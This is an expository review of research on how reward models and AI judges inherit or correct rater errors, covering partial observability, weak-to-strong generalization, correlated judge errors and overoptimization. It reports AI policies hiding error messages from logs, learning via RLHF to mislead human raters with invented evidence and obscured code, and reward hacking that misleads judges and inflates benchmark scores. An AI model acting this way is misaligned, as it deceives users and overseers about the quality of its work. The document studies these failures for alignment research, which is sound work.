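Lang and colleagues study raters who form false beliefs because they see only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI assistant tries to install graphics software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or redirect the message so that the user never sees it. A rater who sees a clean log can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

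They model the rater as comparing expected values. If o and o′ are what the rater sees of two attempts, then

P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β × (expected value given o − expected value given o′) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's expected values in place of the true values, and β measures how consistently the rater chooses. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −2, whether or not the message is visible. If a rater who sees a clean log thinks it 80% likely that the assistant did nothing, the expected value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. The visible failure is worth −2. With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure with probability σ(1.6), or 83%, although the two attempts are equally bad.

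With unlimited labels of this kind, a reward model learns how good each attempt looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best by that standard but not truly best must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding errors. The other is overjustification, where it gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

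They then ask whether a developer who knew exactly what the rater believes could correct the resulting errors. When raters see everything, their choice probabilities determine the value of every attempt up to a constant. When raters see only part, the probabilities can leave more than a constant undetermined. In the software example, suppose an untouched system is worth 2 and a hidden failure −10. A clean log still has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4, so every label stays the same, although hiding a failure is now five times as bad. This ambiguity disappears in some settings, but in others it is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad choices. Small experiments showed that allowing for the rater's limited view can improve the result.

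Showing raters the whole log is a limited remedy, because a log may run to thousands of lines and a rater with three minutes will still see only part of it.

### Raters misled by a trained policy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested RLHF with real people under time pressure. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy with an evaluator that learned from people. The study distinguished three standards that RLHF tends to merge: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it earns in training.

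In one task, a model based on Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (units of text, mostly words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on the Chatbot Arena website. In the second task, a DeepSeek model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest of the available tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

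The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after the training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
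|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves barely became more correct. Raters who are wrong 58.5% of the time do worse than a coin toss, so if their mistakes were spread evenly over the questions, a panel of them would do worse than one rater alone.

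The figures also show that the raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If the share of correct answers stays the same, each extra approval of a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the raters' error rate, while each extra approval of a right answer raises approval and lowers error. In programming, the two rates rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For questions with the task-specific reward, the raters approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones in every hundred.

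After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for, so raters relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but that model's wrong programs typically failed the rater's first test.

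Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the task, so a few gullible people don't explain the rise. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so haste doesn't explain it either. When the researchers rewarded the policy for true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

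The policies were small models from 2023, the raters worked under time pressure, and the study did not vary the amount of feedback. It shows that a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses its raters share, but not that those weaknesses would persist with more feedback.

### A scale that learns opinions

The objection also has a more general form. An ordinary scale measures weight because weight compresses its spring. A device could instead learn to display whatever weight people assign to each object. If people overestimate the weight of large boxes, the device will display the same mistaken numbers, and other people could teach it different numbers. A system that learns about values from human ratings resembles this device. It can learn any opinion that people teach it, so its agreement with them is no evidence that it detects what is actually good.

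That is true of a device that starts out blank, but an evaluator starts as a base model that has already learned a good deal about medicine, code and argument. It is more like a scale that has a working spring but no numbers on its dial until the labels supply them.

Whether mistaken labels do harm depends on the kind of mistake. If people's estimates are used to mark the dial of a scale, and they overstate every weight by a tenth, the scale will read a tenth too high. If they overstate only the weight of red objects, the scale may read slightly high overall, but it will give a red brick and a grey brick of equal weight the same reading because it doesn't respond to colour.

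### Errors that a strong model fails to copy

This is the idea behind weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI with small models as teachers and larger ones, up to GPT-4, as students. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

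(student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

Suppose a student model is trained on labels from a teacher that is right 60% of the time, and the student is then right 75% of the time. If it would be right 90% of the time when trained on true labels, it has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does. The "true" labels in that task were human preferences, so even full recovery would not have shown that a model can avoid the mistakes people make.

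When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fit the teacher's labels exactly would reproduce the teacher and recover none of the gap. One remedy was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. For the weakest teacher and strongest student on the language tasks, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

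A synthetic test isolated the effect of the kind of error in the labels. The researchers took a mid-sized model's internal representations of about 23,000 science questions, each a long list of numbers called features. The teacher was a simple classifier that used only the first few features. The student had all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly. When trained on those labels, the student did little better than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which means it had copied some of the teacher's mistakes. The researchers then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct ones until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these became much more accurate than its labels.

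A third version added random flips to the labels of a teacher that saw 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the predictable ones. If a teacher is predictably wrong on 10% of cases and random flips reduce the accuracy of its labels to 80%, a student of this kind would get back to about 90%, not 100%.

Other experiments tested errors that are especially easy to learn. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the student learned the pattern quickly. In the most extreme case, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the teacher's verdict, so the student needed no skill to copy it. Average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The confidence term, which had previously raised recovery to about 0.8, raised it only to 0.046.

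Human errors may be easy for a model to copy, unlike randomly flipped labels. Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But the teachers were small language models, and nothing in the students' pretraining had prepared them to predict such models' mistakes. Pretraining on human writing does prepare a model to predict what people will think, including their false beliefs. Burns and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons their results may be too optimistic.

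### Conditions under which correction must occur

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions that limit how many of the teacher's mistakes a student can keep. Its running example is a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

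A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that represents the meaning of the whole review may be unable to reproduce it. For example, the rule mislabels a positive review that describes a "horrible" villain, but correctly labels some close paraphrases of it. If the student gives similar reviews the same label, copying the teacher's mistake on the first review would also make it wrong on the paraphrases, and each of those errors would increase its training loss.

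The theorem turns this into three requirements:

- The teacher's error rate α is below one half in each group of cases that share a true label.
- The student is robust, meaning that it gives a case and its neighbours (here, paraphrases) the same verdict.
- The correctly labelled cases have enough mislabelled neighbours. With an expansion of c = 0.85, any large set containing 60% of the correctly labelled cases must have neighbours among at least 51% of the mislabelled ones.

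For a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well, the bound is then

true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 3c/2)

When c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student's true error must be lower than its rate of disagreement with the teacher. The table gives the worst of five training runs on film reviews. The search used to estimate c may have missed worse cases.

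| True label of the reviews | Teacher's error | c | Student's disagreement with teacher | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 35% |

For negative reviews, the formula limits the student's error to 9%, and a tighter version limits it to 5%. The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on these reviews. For positive reviews, the limit is 37%, which is above the teacher's own error rate, and the same student, learning from the same rule, corrected nothing on balance.

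### Removing the labels most likely to be wrong

A developer who could tell which labels were wrong could leave them out of the student's training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate whether a teacher's label is correct from the teacher's internal activity at the moment it finishes an answer. The network learned from questions with known answers, then scored the teacher's labels on new questions. The student trained only on the highest-scoring labels. The table compares this method with training on the same number of randomly chosen teacher labels, and with training on the same number of true labels.

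| Task and student | Teacher's accuracy | Random teacher labels | Trusted teacher labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

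In many of the settings tested, trusted labels were about as good as true ones, a large improvement on the recovery rates of 2023, though the OLMo2 result in chess is a clear exception. Where trusted labels did better than true ones, the main reason was the choice of examples. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the chess puzzles that the network had selected for Qwen3-14B but used the true labels, the student scored 43.6%, well above the 39.9% for an ordinary set of puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but easier puzzles alone did not help the strongest student, so the network must also have been selecting for something else.

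The method still needs some reliable labels for the network to learn from. It transferred to new questions in the same format, but became less accurate when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also reads the teacher's internal activity, which a developer can't do with a human rater. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work. For human raters, a substitute might use the time a rater took, the sources the rater opened and the content of the answers, but experts would first need to check a sample of the labels.

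### When an evaluator can correct its raters

Raters might overlook the harmful dose in fluent answers but notice it in plain ones. If a base model represents the dosing error the same way in both styles, it could learn from the plain answers that such doses are bad and apply this to the fluent ones. To copy the raters, it would have to learn an exception for fluent prose. It may not learn one from a few labels, but it probably will from many, because fluency is easy for a language model to detect, as question length was for the students in the synthetic test. The reply to the objection is therefore weakest for errors that correlate with length, confidence or polish, where more labels from the same raters can make an evaluator worse.

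If raters overlook a wrong dose in every style of answer, the student model has no similar, correctly labelled examples to learn from. Filtering can at best discard the wrong labels, leaving the student to rely on related errors that raters do notice, such as a wrong unit or a dangerous combination of drugs. When 60% of raters miss a flaw, 40% of the labels are still correct, but majority voting can remove even those.

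Giving the evaluator more information than its raters had is not enough to correct their errors either. An evaluator that reads the full installation log can detect the command that hides the error message. But the raters preferred the attempts containing that command, so their labels train the evaluator to score such attempts higher.

A developer can measure how many of its raters' errors an evaluator repeats by using a modest number of expert-checked pairs. Suppose that on new pairs the raters are right 70% of the time, the evaluator is right 75% of the time, and the two agree on 85%. Let x be the share of pairs that both get right and y the share that both get wrong, so x + y = 85%. The evaluator is right on x and on the raters' remaining errors, so x + (30% − y) = 75%. This gives x = 65% and y = 20%. The evaluator has corrected a third of the raters' errors, repeated the other two thirds,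 and made new errors on 5% of pairs. Repeating the measurement after training on 10,000, 100,000 and a million labels from the same raters would show whether the repeated share shrinks or grows with more labels. The experiments on weak teachers used small models or a two-word rule in place of people, so they do not show which would happen with human raters.

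## Differences that the evaluator lacks the knowledge to see

An evaluator can also fail when every label is right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of two database commands for clearing out old accounts. One deletes the accounts marked as inactive, while the other looks just as tidy but omits that condition and deletes every account.

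An evaluator that prefers the second command may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it, in which case better instructions could be enough. It may never have learned the database language, in which case more examples might teach it. Or the text may leave out the deciding fact, such as whether some inactive accounts belong to staff on leave, and labels about other people's databases can't supply that fact.

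### Solving a question and marking it

If judging depends on knowledge, a judge should mark answers more accurately when it can answer the question itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions and, in a separate step, marked three weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect. Its score, F1, combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts):

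F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B as a judge scored 88.8% on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on those it had got wrong. All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they had answered correctly.

The gap is weak evidence that knowledge helps, because when a strong judge can't answer a question, weaker models usually can't either, so most of the answers being judged are wrong. A judge that accepts every answer has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to p, the share of answers that are correct, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If the weaker models answer 80% of the first group of questions correctly and 20% of the second, this judge scores 89% and 33%, almost the same as Llama. The real judges also accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher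 than the share that were correct.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation. It measures how closely solving a question (G) goes with marking it correctly (J), after removing the linear influence of whether the marked answer was right (A):

r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

The result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

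That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a judge solves half of the questions and marks 75% of answers correctly. A plain correlation of 0.25 would mean that it marks about 86% correctly on the questions it solved and 64% on the others, which is a large difference in practice. But difficulty may explain some of the remaining correlation, because the calculation controls only for whether the weaker model's answer was right, and two questions that the weaker model got wrong can differ greatly in difficulty. A stricter test would compare equally strong judges who had and had not solved the same question.

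The experiment also shows that judges do not always use the knowledge they have. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when they graded incorrect answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and it improved grading on MMLU-Pro for judges that could answer more than half of the questions. The method makes a judge's verdicts depend more on whether its own answer is correct, so a judge with a wrong reference tends to reject right answers and accept wrong ones that match its own.

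### Flaws that the judge did not repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied the same link by planting flaws in answers. They took 500 difficult requests, such as programming, mathematics and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed copies of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping a name for a related but wrong one, or inverting a logical condition. It also wrote feedback that a user might give.

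Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every flawed copy, once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had removed the flaw. In 574 cases, Qwen removed the flaw only with the feedback, so that revision was known to be the better of the two. Gemini 3 Flash was asked to judge these pairs. It chose the better revision in 87.7% of the cases where it had removed the same flaw without feedback, and in 72.2% of those where it had needed the feedback.

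This agrees with Lin and colleagues' results better than the wording of the two papers suggests. If the two groups of pairs were the same size, a difference of 15.5 points would correspond to a correlation of about 0.19. The same doubt applies here, since the flaws that Gemini could not repair unaided were probably harder for any judge to notice.

The title's claim that models cannot detect the signal goes further than the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer to its flawed copy in 96.6% to 99.4% of direct comparisons, depending on the kind of flaw. But in the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash removed the flaw only when given feedback, the same judge chose the repaired revision just 54.6% of the time. The direct comparisons produced fewer than 50 failures. Even if all of them fell among those 205 cases, the judge could recognise the flaw in at least three quarters of the cases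 when nothing else differed, so most of its errors did not come from a lack of knowledge. Revisions also change the wording and layout, and those made without feedback contained proportionally more changes of style, which seem to have distracted the judge from the flaw.

Weaker feedback helps to distinguish knowledge that a model has but doesn't use from knowledge that it lacks. A message such as "Wrong" contains no facts about the subject, yet it helped Qwen.

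| Feedback given to Qwen3-8B | Flaws removed |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 65.9% |
| How to correct it | 80.8% |

Qwen apparently had the knowledge to repair about a tenth of the flaws but used it only after somebody objected. The further gain from being told the correction roughly indicates how much knowledge it lacked, though a correction also means the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

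Planted flaws make the better answer easy to identify, but they limit what the experiment can show. A Gemini model generated them, so they can't involve facts outside every model's knowledge. Human annotators confirmed that the flaws had spoiled 92% of the technical answers they checked but only 59% of the creative ones, and the researchers left the creative answers out of their main results. The annotators could not rule out that a revision had removed the flaw but damaged something else, so a few of the verdicts counted as errors may have been reasonable.

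The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations. The judge chose the revision that addressed the complaint in only 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. These figures are much less reliable than those for the planted flaws, because the automatic check of whether a revision had addressed the complaint agreed poorly with human annotators. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the real complaints and 0.81 for the planted flaws.

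### Rules and isolated facts

When the knowledge is missing, the value of more labels depends on whether one case helps with the next. An evaluator that learns from examples that a child's dose depends on body weight can apply this to drugs it has never seen. Learning the boiling point of one solvent does little for another. If there are N equally common facts and each of n labelled pairs concerns one of them at random, the share of facts that appear in training is

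1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N)

With 10,000 facts, 1,000 pairs cover about 10% of them, 10,000 pairs cover 63%, and 100,000 pairs cover nearly all. These figures are optimistic, because a preference label, unlike a critique, doesn't contain the fact.

The citation experiment suggests that an evaluator can learn some knowledge of a field from labels, since the larger evaluator improved much more in physics when its training included physics. By contrast, the smallest reward model trained on StackExchange votes did not improve on tests with checkable answers.

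### Facts that are not in the text

Some feedback depends on facts about the user. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the complaints in real conversations as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%.

If a tenth of the people who ask for pasta are vegan, an evaluator that always favours the recipe with cheese will be wrong for a tenth of users, no matter how many labels it receives. Stating the user's diet in the prompt could remove the error.

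Nobody can add such a sentence when the missing fact lies in the future, such as the result of an experiment. A developer might hope to do better by averaging several models' predictions, but this works poorly if they make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For k forecasters with the same error variance σ² and correlation ρ,

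variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging three forecasters would cut the variance by two thirds if they were independent, but with a correlation of 0.77 the cut is only about 15%. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, and questions with more surprising outcomes can produce higher correlations in any group.

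### Second opinions from similar models

The same formula shows how much evidence a panel of judges provides. Setting the variance equal to that of n independent judges gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to, n, approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. A panel with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore never be equivalent to more than two independent judges.

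*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used preference pairs from RewardBench 2 and included more recent models.

| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges |
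|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

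Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, and 0.40 between Gemini models. The three most accurate judges were right on about 92% of pairs. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, when one is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is

0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 60%

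Labels from another evaluator of this kind would do little to correct an evaluator's mistakes, because they would repeat most of them. Adding small open models made the errors more independent, but these models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong and three judges each disagreed with 8% of labels overall, their errors would appear correlated at about 0.3 even if they erred independently. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping labels made little difference to the correlation for the ten small-model judges. But strong judges make fewer mistakes, so wrong labels would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

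Multiple-choice tests show that models often choose the same wrong answer too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors.

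Shared errors can distort a comparison when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will mark 55% + 9% = 64% of the weaker model's answers correct. A stronger model might be right on 90%, with both it and the judge right on 76% and both wrong on 6%. At the same rate of shared errors, the judge will mark 76% + 3.6%, or about 80%, of its answers correct. The stronger model's true lead of 30 points over the weaker one then shrinks to about 16. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones.

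*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is no evidence of collective knowledge.

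### When checking is easier than solving

An evaluator can sometimes judge an answer without being able to produce it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the argument that comparing answers is easier than writing them, but maintains that a model's weakness at a task may still undermine its judgement of that task.

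Which view is right depends largely on what the answer contains. A judge can check a multiplication, a worked proof or a quotation with its source, but a boiling point stated on its own gives it nothing to check. Seeing two answers together also helps if they differ in only one place, because the judge then knows where to look. Even when Gemini 3 Flash had not repaired the flaw unaided, it chose the repaired revision 72.2% of the time, so it could often recognise a correction it had failed to make.

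On other problems, checking an answer seems almost as hard as finding one. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected 116 school-level mathematics problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and paired its answers with correct ones. Judges that could run code agreed with the correct label only around 56% of the time. A judge with more detailed instructions but no tools did better than all of them.

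### Bringing in information

Findeis and colleagues got much larger gains on other tasks. For long factual answers, their system split the text into claims and searched the web for each one. For programs, it ran the code and gave the result to the judge. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

| Task and instructions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
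| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

The detailed instructions asked the judge to write its own answer first. Those instructions alone raised its accuracy on factual answers by 15 points, and adding web search raised it by only two more. Much of the knowledge was apparently already in the model, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment with the judge's own answers.

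Running code made a larger difference, but some of that gain came from correcting a bias. When the judge couldn't run code, it did worse than guessing because it preferred faulty programs by GPT-4 to the working solutions supplied with the problems. But on simple programming tasks, where judges without tools were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 generation, so the gains may differ in size for current judges.

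An evaluator with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answer agreed with a human grader in 98% to 100% of cases. The paper doesn't report how the judge did without it, so how much the answer helped is unknown.

References also help human graders. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded legal answers using the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and the paper notes that reliable grading was feasible without specialised legal expertise. A model's grades matched the human ones in 88.3% of cases. The model accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and 3% of those they considered incorrect, a d′ of about 2.9. Most of its errors came from being too strict, often with answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

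Expert notes can provide the standard when no single reference answer exists. In the Skywork labelling experiment, human checking helped more when annotators had such notes, and most when they also searched the web and ran code. An evaluator trained on these labels can learn rules that apply to new cases, but it will still need the source or the tool each time it judges an isolated fact. Developers could also reward an evaluator for deciding correctly when to run a program, look something up or ask the user a question, since that skill may carry over to facts missing from its training data.

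## What happens when another model is trained against the evaluator

An evaluator can rank 98% of test pairs correctly and still provide a poor training signal. For example, suppose a policy can answer a prompt in many ways, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 100. The evaluator scores 99% of the possible answers exactly right but gives 100 to the other 1%, which are worthless. In a test on randomly chosen pairs, just under 2% of the pairs contain one worthless answer and one ordinary one, so the evaluator ranks about 98% of the pairs correctly.

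Now suppose that a developer has the policy write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the batch contains even one worthless answer, that answer wins. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and since the best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of 100n/(n + 1),

average true quality = 0.99ⁿ × 100n/(n + 1)

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
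|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 50 | 40% | 98.8 | 59.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 99.6 | 36.2 |
| 500 | 99% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Letting the evaluator choose from up to ten answers helps, because it scores good answers higher than mediocre ones. With more than ten, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at the score will think the answers are still improving.

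Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes what the policy writes instead of filtering it. Developers often add a penalty, with a strength β, for drifting away from the original policy. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the overrated answers score 3 points more than all the others, which have the same score as each other. Their share of the policy's output then grows from 1% to 17% with β = 1, and to 80% with β = 0.5. With β = 0.5, the evaluator's accuracy on pairs where one answer is better drops from 98% to about 11%, although the evaluator itself hasn't changed.

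When a model is trained against an evaluator, its score can keep rising after its true quality starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they call the model's exploitation of the evaluator's errors reward hacking. Gao and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 2023. Since nobody can measure true quality directly, they used one evaluator's scores in its place and trained other evaluators to imitate them. As a model trained against one of these imitators, its score from the imitator kept rising, but its score from the original evaluator eventually fell.

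### Ordinary judges and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models to test whether it is safer to train a model against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. They used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge, whose scores stood in for true quality. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used these scores as labels to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

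The ordinary judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the reference score. With s as the reference score and ŝ as the judge's, the reward was

(81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

A judge still earned 0.99 when it was off by one point, and 0.89 when it was off by three. The researchers then used each judge to train three small policies, one built on Llama 3.1 and two on Qwen models, for up to 1,200 steps.

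Policies trained against ordinary judges showed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had seen. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then dropped sharply. Larger ordinary judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original policy.

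With the two larger reasoning judges, the reference scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps instead of dropping, then rose steeply, almost to the maximum for some policies. But Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had got its high scores by misleading the judge. The steep rise came when the policy learned to do this, and an experiment that ended after 500 steps would have missed it.

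A different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also missed the problem when it served as the judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained by a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, had also learned to mislead judges. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. The Qwen policies trained with the first kind of reasoning judge scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends on the starting model.

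A judge's agreement with the reference on fixed answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Ordinary, 14B, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
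| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation of the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 4B, with imitation | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, with imitation | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The ordinary judge with written criteria had the highest agreement of the five, but policies still exploited it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes. The fixed test used answers from a pool of existing models, none of which had trained against the judge, so it contained few of the answers that the policies later found.

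The length of the reasoning also mattered. Judges that learned from brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to more reward hacking than judges that learned from reasoning of about 200 tokens. On average, policies trained with either kind of judge did not match those trained with the full reasoning judge, which wrote about 980 tokens per verdict.

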